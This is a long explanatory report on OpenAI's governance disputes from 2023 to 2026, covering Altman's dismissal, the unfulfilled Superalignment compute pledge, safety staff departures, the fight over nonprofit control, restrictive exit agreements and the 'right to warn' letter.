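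One of Murati's complaints was about safety. She testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the internal board that reviewed models for safety, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Sutskever's memo described a similar episode involving GPT-4 Turbo, but he had not checked it with the lawyer concerned. He admitted in 2025 that he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also said the directors' process had been rushed because they were inexperienced.

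In video testimony played at the trial, Toner said there was "no one single cause" for Altman's removal, but a pattern of behaviour relating to his honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley said that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. The deployment of GPT-4 in India was another warning sign for the board, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. At the trial, Altman denied being dishonest and called himself an honest and trustworthy businessperson.

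These witnesses have interests of their own. Musk owns a competing AI company, and Murati and Sutskever have each founded one. But Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified and thought it was probably paying his legal fees, so he also had reasons to go easy on it.

### Was safety the issue?

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Sam Altman's dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, it found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. Taylor told reporters that it was "simply a breakdown in trust between the board and Mr. Altman", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

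The review warrants caution because OpenAI published only a summary, and Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the work, got their board seats through the settlement that brought Altman back. During the negotiations, Altman had suggested to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that Taylor should handle the investigation. But WilmerHale's findings partly supported the old board. The firm found that the board's public statement had accurately described its reasons, and that the board had acted within its discretion, although Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond, which matches Sutskever's later testimony.

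Neither WilmerHale nor Toner traced the dismissal to one dangerous product, but they differ over whether a loss of trust can be kept separate from safety. The old board has a good point here. Directors depend on management for information, so a board that gets unreliable answers can't oversee safety, even when every model released so far has been harmless. Schizer, whom Musk's lawyers had paid at least $300,000, made a similar argument. He said that, assuming Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review and had falsely told others that it did not need one, no board should accept that conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe.

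But the same reasoning could make almost any lie by a chief executive a safety matter. Many of the examples in Sutskever's memo were about management, such as who would run research and what Altman had told each of the candidates. The directors might well have dismissed him over those alone. The available evidence suggests that distrust caused the dismissal, and that safety was one reason at least some directors thought the distrust mattered so much.

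### What the staff were choosing between

The letter cannot show how much its signers valued safety, because neither option was clearly safer. They could back Altman and probably keep the company, or back four directors who would not explain themselves and perhaps lose it. Most signers had never heard the allegation about the safety board. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* reported that they accused the directors of lacking "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". Someone who feared an AI catastrophe could have signed because they thought OpenAI under Altman was safer than a Microsoft subsidiary with no nonprofit above it.

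By threatening to move to Microsoft, the signers showed some willingness to take their work out of the nonprofit's control altogether, even though they had accepted that safeguard in writing when they joined. The threat may have been a bluff, but people who put the safeguard first would have been less likely to make it.

The disagreement was clearer when the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. The signers quoted this view in their letter to criticise the board, yet it was close to OpenAI's official position. The Charter commits the company to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that is close to building artificial general intelligence first. In 2019 OpenAI had also said it was willing to merge with an organisation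 that shared its values, even if investors received nothing.

That weekend the directors briefly discussed such a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. Sutskever recalled that he was "very unhappy" about the idea and that the other directors were much more supportive. The talks soon ended because of practical obstacles.

The directors were more willing than the staff to give up OpenAI as an independent company. This was partly because the independent directors held no equity and did not depend on OpenAI for their jobs, and partly because beliefs about the situation differed. Sutskever said that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which the company's destruction would serve the mission, but that November 2023 was definitely not one of them. He and Toner may have agreed on the principle and disagreed about how bad things were. Any difference in values was over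 how much OpenAI's survival mattered, and the letter is better evidence of that than of staff indifference to safety.

The outcome still affected safety oversight. In March 2024 the new board gave Altman back his board seat, added three directors, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI during the crisis, testified in 2026 that she had worried at the time because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the ones they replaced.

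## OpenAI, 2023 to 2026: the compute pledge and nonprofit control

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a large share of its computing power to research on controlling AI systems far more intelligent than people. Less than a year later, it closed the team created for this work. In 2024, its leaders also tried to drop an older promise that the nonprofit would control the business, but OpenAI partly kept that promise. Staff or former staff defended both commitments, so comparing the outcomes gives some idea of how much their efforts mattered.

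### The wording of the pledge

Every team at a frontier AI company wants more computing power, or "compute", which comes from specialised chips. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would spend four years working out how to make superintelligent systems follow human intentions. Sutskever, then chief scientist and a director, would lead it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI would set aside "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" for this work. Leike called this "not a small amount" at the time, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

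The amount was also unclear. "Secured to date" seems to limit the pledge to compute that OpenAI already had or had contracted for in July 2023, although the South China Morning Post took it to mean a fifth of the company's compute. The wording didn't specify how to spread the 20% over four years. A source quoted in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) said nobody ever told the team whether to expect 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of it in the fourth.

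Suppose that the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 came to 100 units a year, and that its total supply then doubled annually, reaching 800 units in the fourth year. The possible readings would produce very different amounts:

| Reading of the pledge | Units in first year | Units over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of OpenAI's whole supply each year | 20 | 300 |
| 20% of the July 2023 supply each year | 20 | 80 |
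| 5% of the July 2023 supply each year | 5 | 20 |
| 1% of the July 2023 supply for three years, then 17% | 1 | 20 |

The most generous reading of the pledge would give the team fifteen times as much compute as the least generous. Under the least generous reading, leadership could give the team almost nothing for three years and still claim to be on schedule.

OpenAI had also pledged the compute to the alignment problem without reserving it for the Superalignment team. It called the team its main bet but expected many others to contribute, so it could have counted alignment research elsewhere in the company towards the 20%. Leike and Sutskever, whom the announcement lists as its authors, had the most to gain from a precise promise, but they either didn't see the need for one or couldn't get one approved.

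### The refused requests

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that Superalignment never received a separate allocation. It had to compete in the ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and it got far less than 20%. The team could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budgets, but the leadership routinely refused. The team still published some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

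According to the same sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati helped make the decisions. Murati had also complained that Altman misled her about a safety review, so OpenAI's executives do not divide neatly into those who cared about safety and those who didn't. A chief technology officer has to divide scarce chips among many teams, and might refuse a request she would have made herself if she led Superalignment.

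Kahn's sources all said the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after the November 2023 crisis, while one said the team had struggled for compute from the beginning. The sources were anonymous, and some or all of them may have sympathised with the team. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

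The timing matters because Sutskever, according to these sources, was the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute. He never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement. If the shortage began then, the pledge had depended on his support, but if it began earlier, even the support of a board member had not been enough. Both accounts may be partly right, since the shortage could have existed from the start and then worsened.

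The headline on Kahn's article said that OpenAI "never delivered" the compute. Technically, it was too early to know, because the four-year period runs until July 2027 and only ten months had passed. But OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any figures for what it has spent on the problem. Without figures or an agreed way to calculate the 20%, outsiders can't tell whether the company has kept the pledge.

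### Leike's resignation and OpenAI's reply

Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned a few days later. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about "the company’s core priorities for quite some time" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He said that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute.

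This is among the most direct public claims that staff and leaders at OpenAI wanted different things. But people can set different priorities because they hold different beliefs. Leike thought OpenAI was long overdue in getting serious about the implications of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Someone who expected AGI to arrive later, or to be easier to control, could value safety just as much and still give Leike's team fewer chips.

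Sutskever's farewell was much milder. He said he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial". He may have meant it, but the statement is weak evidence of his views because departing employees at the time faced exit agreements that forbade them to criticise the company.

OpenAI told the remaining members of the Superalignment team, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike publicly and agreed that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work". They wanted much more emphasis on rigorous testing of the models OpenAI was currently developing. When it announced Superalignment, OpenAI had also proposed to study many of the team's research problems empirically, using existing models, although Kahn contrasted the testing Altman and Brockman wanted with theoretical work on future models. The disagreement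 was at least partly about which models to prepare for. Altman and Brockman may sincerely have believed that they learned more from near-term testing. It was also the kind of safety work that a company with products to release most needed.

Leike had little leverage. OpenAI demonstrated a new model, GPT-4o, that week, and there is no sign that its release depended on his team. His resignation brought the dispute to public attention, but the company still closed the team. Leike told the remaining employees that he was counting on them to change the culture.

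### How many safety staff left in 2024

Kahn counted at least six other safety researchers, from various teams, who had left in the months before Leike and Sutskever did. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, gave the best-known figure for the departures. He told Goldman for *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained.

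The number of departures is fairly well supported. Goldman named ten people, including Leike and Sutskever, and Kokotajlo makes eleven of the roughly 14. The percentage is less certain because it depends on who counted as working on AGI safety. Kokotajlo had been gone for four months when he gave the figure, although he still had friends in the field at OpenAI. Some reassigned Superalignment staff were doing similar research elsewhere in the company, and others may have stopped such research without leaving. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record but did not give its own count. It is also unclear how quickly other OpenAI staff were leaving, so it is hard to say how unusual the losses were.

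Kokotajlo could not speak for everyone's reasons, but he suspected that many shared his belief that OpenAI was close to building AGI and not ready for the consequences. He described a "chilling effect" on research about the risks and said the communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence over what the company published. He was also disappointed that OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful models. He recalled that the plan in 2022 was for companies to make voluntary commitments on dangerous capabilities that could later serve as a template for laws.

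The departures were uncoordinated, and Kokotajlo described them as "people sort of individually giving up". By contrast, the joint threat to quit in November 2023 had made the board give way within days. Fourteen people who leave separately over several months are far easier to replace or do without than staff who leave together, and each departure leaves fewer colleagues to object to the next decision.

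Kokotajlo thought that people at AI companies come to believe humanity would benefit if their own company won the race to AGI because their incentives favour that conclusion. He did not accuse those who stayed of bad faith. If he was right, people's different positions had led them to sincerely different beliefs. Incentives can also influence safety researchers, whose jobs give them a reason to want to believe that the danger is serious.

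### Later closures and departures

OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when its head, Miles Brundage, left. The team had advised on how well prepared the company and the world were for AGI. Brundage thought neither was ready, but said he was leaving mainly to work independently and publish more freely.

In September 2024 Altman announced a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026, moved its seven members to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Much of the team's job was to explain OpenAI's mission to employees and the public, so disbanding it was a smaller loss to safety research than one might assume from its name. Data Phoenix adds that the team was also supposed to check that the company's internal operations matched that mission.

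Achiam left OpenAI altogether that summer. So did Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been there less than a year. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports these departures alongside those of the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer, as the company prepared for an expected stock market listing. One source called the changes a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. The article gives no evidence that the safety staff left in protest, and a purge of safety advocates is a less obvious explanation because commercial executives left at the same time. In October 2026, by contrast, the company dismissed three safety researchers.

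Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in protest on 9 February 2026 over the introduction of advertising in ChatGPT, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She had spent two years there as a researcher, working on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models. She was concerned that users had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious doubts in the belief that it had no hidden agenda, and that advertisers could use this material to manipulate them. She did not object to advertising in itself.

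OpenAI had promised to keep advertisements clearly separate from the chatbot's answers. Hitzig expected the first version of the ads to respect that promise but doubted that later versions would, because the company was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules", as The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* quotes her. Altman had himself called this sort of future dystopian, and Hitzig's argument did not depend on his having bad values, because she was predicting how revenue pressure would affect anyone running the company. Her proposed remedies included independent bodies with real power to decide how OpenAI uses personal data.

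### The attempt to end nonprofit control

OpenAI's nonprofit board was supposed to resist commercial pressure, but in 2024 OpenAI planned to turn the business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer oversee. Investors had reportedly been uneasy about the nonprofit's power since its board dismissed Altman. OpenAI's lawyers later argued in court that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind in an expensive race, according to The Decoder (2026).

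OpenAI's leadership could refuse a request for chips without asking anyone outside the company, but this plan needed the cooperation of the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit was incorporated, and California, where it held charitable assets. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of charities in the state, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Jennings opened a review on 9 October 2024 and coordinated it with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

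Six months later, on 11 April 2025, twelve former employees asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, represented by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. They accused the company of betraying the mission that had attracted them to it (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). They argued that giving up the nonprofit's controlling role would "fundamentally violate its mission" (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight*). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief, finding that it contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions then before her. Those facts about OpenAI's past were probably the most useful thing the former employees had to offer, but she was not the right audience for them at that stage.

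On 17 April the attorneys general received *Not for Private Gain*, a 25-page letter with more than 30 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Joseph Stiglitz, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure*. Newsday counted ten former OpenAI employees among them. *Not for Private Gain* argued that OpenAI's legal purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, not to build AGI, so a change that helped the company build it faster would not necessarily serve that purpose. Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, was worried about who would own and control the technology once it existed.

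A separate coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had petitioned Bonta on 9 April. OpenAI replied on 15 May in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), accusing the coalition of "serious misconceptions". It had already given way on the main point on 5 May, when it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

### What the nonprofit kept

OpenAI completed the revised restructuring, known as a recapitalisation, in October 2025. The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of it, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. The Foundation controls the company despite its minority stake because its special Class N shares give it the sole power to appoint directors and the power to remove them.

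The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware commitments also protect safety decisions. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The board's Safety and Security Committee stays within the nonprofit and can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, the same month it closed its Superalignment team. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not sit on that board.

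OpenAI used to cap its investors' profits and reserve any excess for the nonprofit, but shareholders in the new company have ordinary stock with no cap. Directors must still consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions, but no longer in every business decision. These changes gave leaders much of what they needed to raise money. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's cooperation. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's services.

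The nonprofit's remaining control also has weak points. Its board can give up its Class N shares. It must notify the California attorney general at least 21 days before consenting to a change of control, which gives the attorney general time to go to court but no automatic veto. Only two of the nonprofit's directors must be from outside the company's board, so most of them may be overseeing a board they sit on. Directors on both boards must take annual training on their duties to the mission, but the company's own chief compliance officer helps provide it.

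Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. He overlooked the nonprofit board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023, but Altman's return within five days supports his broader doubt. The 2025 agreements strengthen the nonprofit's legal position, but employees could still threaten to resign en masse, as they did in 2023 when they defeated the board.

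### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued over its turn towards profit. He asked the court to undo the for-profit structure and to order $150 billion in damages for a charitable trust, according to Fortune (2026). He also wanted Altman off the board. The former employees opposed the same plan, but Musk owned a rival company and so had a commercial interest in hindering OpenAI that they did not obviously share.

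In May 2026 a nine-member jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed the case. Musk had three years to bring a claim for breach of a charitable trust. He argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know about it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI replied that his donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit business in 2019.

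The jurors decided the case on the timing of the lawsuit, so they never reached the question of whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission, according to the Daily Journal. The verdict therefore does not show whether the restructuring was lawful. Musk said he would appeal, and in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* he calls the outcome a precedent for looting charities.

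### Why nonprofit control fared better

Leadership could let the compute pledge lapse by refusing requests for compute each quarter. No single refusal clearly broke the promise, and nobody outside the company had to approve one. Ending nonprofit control, however, required a single visible transaction, which officials with legal powers could examine and try to block. The nonprofit's purpose was also written into its certificate of incorporation, whereas the pledge of 20% of compute appeared in a blog post.

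How much each promise constrained the company probably mattered as well. Every chip that went to Superalignment was unavailable for training or running a product, whereas the nonprofit's right to appoint directors constrains the company very little until the two disagree. OpenAI may have kept this promise in part because it could satisfy investors without breaking it. The attorneys general would have been much less certain to prevail if investors had refused to accept any nonprofit control.

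It is hard to credit former staff with the reversal. It came 24 days after they tried to file their brief and 18 days after the letter reached the attorneys general, but Jennings had been reviewing the plan for almost seven months. Her department attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. Public officials have a reason to claim success, but OpenAI's own announcement in May 2025 also credited discussions with the two offices, along with conversations with civic leaders. Musk's lawsuit, then pending, may have added pressure because a court might have undone the conversion, but Jennings's account does not mention it.

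The attorneys general were probably indispensable, because the same letter would have had much less force if no official could have acted on it. Former employees may have helped by showing that people who knew the company considered nonprofit control essential to its mission, and by making a quiet approval politically awkward. It is unclear how much difference this made, because the two offices have not said what evidence persuaded them.

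The twelve former employees who signed the 2025 brief defending the nonprofit also can't be taken to represent OpenAI's staff as a whole. In November 2023, almost the entire workforce had said in writing that they were prepared to leave the nonprofit and move to Microsoft.

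## OpenAI, 2024: exit agreements and the "right to warn" letter

Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned, which for some was worth millions of dollars. It dropped the demand within a week of the news becoming public. Two weeks later, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies for more freedom to speak about risks. In July, a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements also became public.

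### What a leaver had to sign

OpenAI employees received much of their pay in units, share-like stakes in the company. A quarter normally vested after a year and the rest in monthly instalments over the next three years. People in the technology industry generally regard vested equity as their own property, like salary they have already been paid. At OpenAI, vested equity came with a condition that appeared in three documents.

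The first was the contract that governed the units, OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023). Under it, anyone who left and did not sign a "general release of claims" within 60 days would lose all their units, including the vested ones. A release of claims is ordinarily a promise not to sue over past events. The clause required a release "in form and substance acceptable to the Company" and did not mention criticism, so even an employee who read it carefully could not tell what they would have to sign.

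The second was a short letter confirming the employee's resignation. In the version Vox published, OpenAI (2024) repeated the 60-day condition in one plain sentence.

The third document was the release itself, which went far beyond a promise not to sue:

- The leaver had seven days to sign, after which the document was void.
- In return, the leaver kept their vested units and received nothing else.
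- The leaver could not make disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI’s reputation". This had no end date, and it covered true statements as well as false ones.
- The leaver had to keep the terms secret forever. They could tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and their immediate family, but would be liable if any of these people told anyone else.
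- If OpenAI established a breach, it could take back the equity and recover its legal costs.

Departing employees had 60 days to provide a release, but the one OpenAI offered expired after seven days, so anyone who wanted longer needed the company to send another. Vox saw emails in which OpenAI resisted requests for more time. It told one person who wanted two more weeks that not signing "could impact your equity" and that it was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

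The release let former employees give information to government agencies and obey court orders. It mainly prevented them from criticizing OpenAI to journalists, other researchers and the public. This was a serious restriction for someone worried about AI safety, because in 2024 there was often no agency with rules about the danger they had in mind.

OpenAI could also make equity nearly worthless without cancelling it. After one former employee refused the first agreement and hired a lawyer, the company stopped threatening to cancel his units and told him instead that people who didn't sign could not take part in future tender offers. These sales were the main way to turn units into cash while OpenAI remained private, and the Aestas agreement let the company choose who took part. Other clauses let it buy out a former employee at fair market value at any time, or cancel the units of someone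 it had removed as a member for certain reasons, including a good-faith finding that their membership was materially harmful to the company. Vox described the power to cancel units as covering anyone OpenAI dismissed, but the agreement's wording is somewhat narrower.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who quit in April 2024, did not sign the exit agreement. He found the equity hard to value but estimated that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He said he wasn't sure whether the sacrifice had been worth it. Refusing to sign left him free to criticise OpenAI, but the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined still barred him from revealing its secrets.

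Anyone who signed the exit agreement promised to keep its terms secret, so the arrangement could stay hidden as long as nearly everyone signed. Kokotajlo refused to sign and so had made no such promise. He gave details to Kelsey Piper, the journalist who broke the story for Vox.

Those who signed may have cared as much about safety as Kokotajlo did. Someone with children, debts or less confidence of finding another job might have agreed with him about everything and still signed. OpenAI's later promises meant that he would not lose his equity, but he could not have known this when he refused to sign.

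### The apologies and the signatures

Piper's first article appeared on 17 May 2024. OpenAI told her that it would not take equity from people who refused to sign. When she asked whether this was a change of policy, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality" (Vox, 2024).

Altman apologised the next day. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. "i did not know this was happening and i should have," he wrote. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees in a message that the provision dated from 2019, that "the team" had noticed it about a month earlier, and that the delay was his fault. The message later leaked.

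On 22 May Vox published the documents. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, had signed the resignation letter, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release. Altman had signed the Aestas agreement of April 2023 in three places, both for the company that managed the equity and, through a power of attorney, for the employees who held it.

Kwon's signature is more damaging than Altman's. The cancellation clause is on page 51 of the Aestas agreement, and chief executives often sign long contracts on their lawyers' advice. Altman had every opportunity to know about the clause, but his signature doesn't prove that he did. Kwon signed the letter as general counsel, and it is short and states its condition in plain English. He almost certainly knew about the condition, although he may not have thought about its effect on people until someone objected.

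Altman's point that nobody had lost their equity is a weak defence, even if true, because most departing employees signed and OpenAI had no need to carry out its threat. Anyone told that they could never sell their units also stood to lose a similar sum, even though they would technically have kept their equity.

The documents are poor evidence that OpenAI's leaders meant to silence warnings about AI. The equity provision dates from 2019, years before the disputes over Superalignment, and the ban on disparagement covered complaints about pay or bad management as much as those about safety. But there is good evidence that some senior people were willing to put heavy pressure on former colleagues to protect the company's reputation. When a departing employee found a lawyer, someone chose to replace one threat with another, which is hard to explain as the result of an old template that nobody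 had read. Vox could not establish who authorised the change.

### How OpenAI withdrew the terms

OpenAI announced on 22 May that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from existing ones, except where the company had made the same promise in return. In a memo to former staff, it said it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit papers, and would not enforce the ban on recruiting its employees.

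Piper was confident that the release reached almost everyone. She knew of nobody who had signed since 2019 and not received the email, except people with mutual agreements. She said Ilya Sutskever was among them, so his mild farewell that month is still hard to interpret.

In *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online discussion of who was free to speak, one former employee recalled that OpenAI had released them from the non-disparagement clause but apparently still barred them from mentioning that it had existed. OpenAI gave permission to mention it when asked, but others may have kept quiet without asking.

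The company also did not promise that everyone could sell their equity on equal terms. It said former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price regardless of where they worked, and it did not expect this to change. Vox wanted a firm commitment that OpenAI would never exclude anyone from selling for criticising it or refusing to sign an exit agreement.

Still, this was a quick and real concession, and publicity seems the most likely cause. Kwon's account suggests that the company had begun to reconsider the provision in April, but it still held leavers to the seven-day deadline that spring. After the article, it gave up the main terms in five days. Vox reported a "firestorm" inside OpenAI, understandably, since the threat concerned every employee with equity, including those who had no worries about AI. Superalignment's shortage of computing power had directly affected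 only a small team. The concession was also easy to make. OpenAI lost some control over what former staff said, but it did not have to delay a product or give up any chips, and it avoided defending unusual contract terms in court.

### The letter of 4 June 2024

The thirteen people who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) wanted more than an end to OpenAI's exit agreement. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, and two came from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

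Four signatories would be about 0.5% of the roughly 770 people who worked at OpenAI the previous November, but their anonymity suggests that signing felt risky even after Altman's apology.

The signatories asked companies to accept four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
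2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns with those bodies or the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

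William Saunders, a signatory who had left OpenAI earlier that year, said the four principles grew out of the non-disclosure agreements and the dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, according to Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC calling for action* (2024). Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, had refused to sign the November 2023 letter against the board. The commentary *OpenAI #8* summarises his account, in which he wrote a memo about poor cybersecurity, sent it to the board after a serious security incident, and was reprimanded for it. OpenAI later dismissed him for leaking information that he said was not confidential. This is only his account, and the company had not responded to it when the commentary appeared. If he was right, employees could be punished for telling the board about a risk unless they could do so anonymously, as the second principle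 proposed.

The signatories argued that existing whistleblower protections were not enough because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated. For example, a company might plan three weeks of tests for a dangerous capability, finish them in one, and release the model. If no law requires the tests, an employee who thinks the release is reckless has no crime to report, and the usual protections may not apply. Lawmakers and some companies have since tried to fill this gap.

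The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept because staff would decide for themselves when internal channels had failed, and an employee who lost an argument might sincerely believe the channels had failed. The signatories conceded that once an adequate anonymous process exists, people should use it first, and that they should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. Until then, the signatories wanted employees to remain free to go to the public.

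The signatories blamed the "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" that leaders face, and did not portray the leaders as having bad values. They also doubted that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could overcome those incentives. Seven months earlier, OpenAI's bespoke structure had failed to withstand pressure from its staff and investors.

### Where were the specifics?

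Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that anyone hoping for dramatic revelations would be disappointed. In an interview that accompanied the letter, Kokotajlo made one specific complaint. According to him, some employees thought that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had begun using an updated GPT-4 before it was properly tested. The company denied this. The complaint was probably about the deployment of GPT-4 in India, which had also worried OpenAI's old board, so it was not just a rumour among junior staff.

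In the letter, the signatories answer the criticism by saying that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from saying more. This is reasonable. Kokotajlo had refused the exit agreement but not the terms he accepted on joining, and the current employees risked their jobs. But people with nothing alarming to reveal could give the same answer, so it isn't evidence of hidden dangers. The case for the four principles doesn't depend on such evidence, because a safe channel for reporting is useful even at a company where there is currently nothing to report.

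A more concrete example emerged in July, when the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety team had rushed its testing of GPT-4o to meet the company's self-imposed May launch date. Senator Charles Grassley wrote to Altman that this had prompted several current and former employees to speak out (Grassley, 2024). Rushed testing was the kind of problem the signatories of the "right to warn" letter had in mind, since it could worry staff without breaking any law.

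### The complaint to the SEC

One or more anonymous whistleblowers complained about the agreements under securities law. An SEC rule forbids anyone from impeding people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency. In a letter of 1 July 2024, their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, urged the SEC's chair to investigate. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) lists four alleged violations: OpenAI's agreements failed to exempt reports to the SEC from the ban on disparagement, required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, kept unlawful agreements secret, and made employees give up the financial awards that US law offers whistleblowers.

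The release that Vox published supports some of these allegations better than others. It requires departing employees to keep its terms secret and to waive any "monetary or other recovery" from claims an agency pursues on their behalf. They also need the chief operating officer's written consent to disclose confidential information. But under another clause, nothing in the agreement stops them from giving information to a state or federal agency, which seems to answer the first two allegations. The whistleblowers may have had other agreements in mind, since they gave the SEC several documents and their complaint also covered employment contracts.

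Kohn wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a non-disclosure agreement, make the company tell past and current employees about the violations and their rights, fine it for each improper agreement, and order it to correct its "culture of secrecy". Withdrawing the terms in May did not necessarily protect OpenAI, because in 2015 the SEC had penalised the engineering company KBR over a similar restriction even though KBR agreed to correct its wording.

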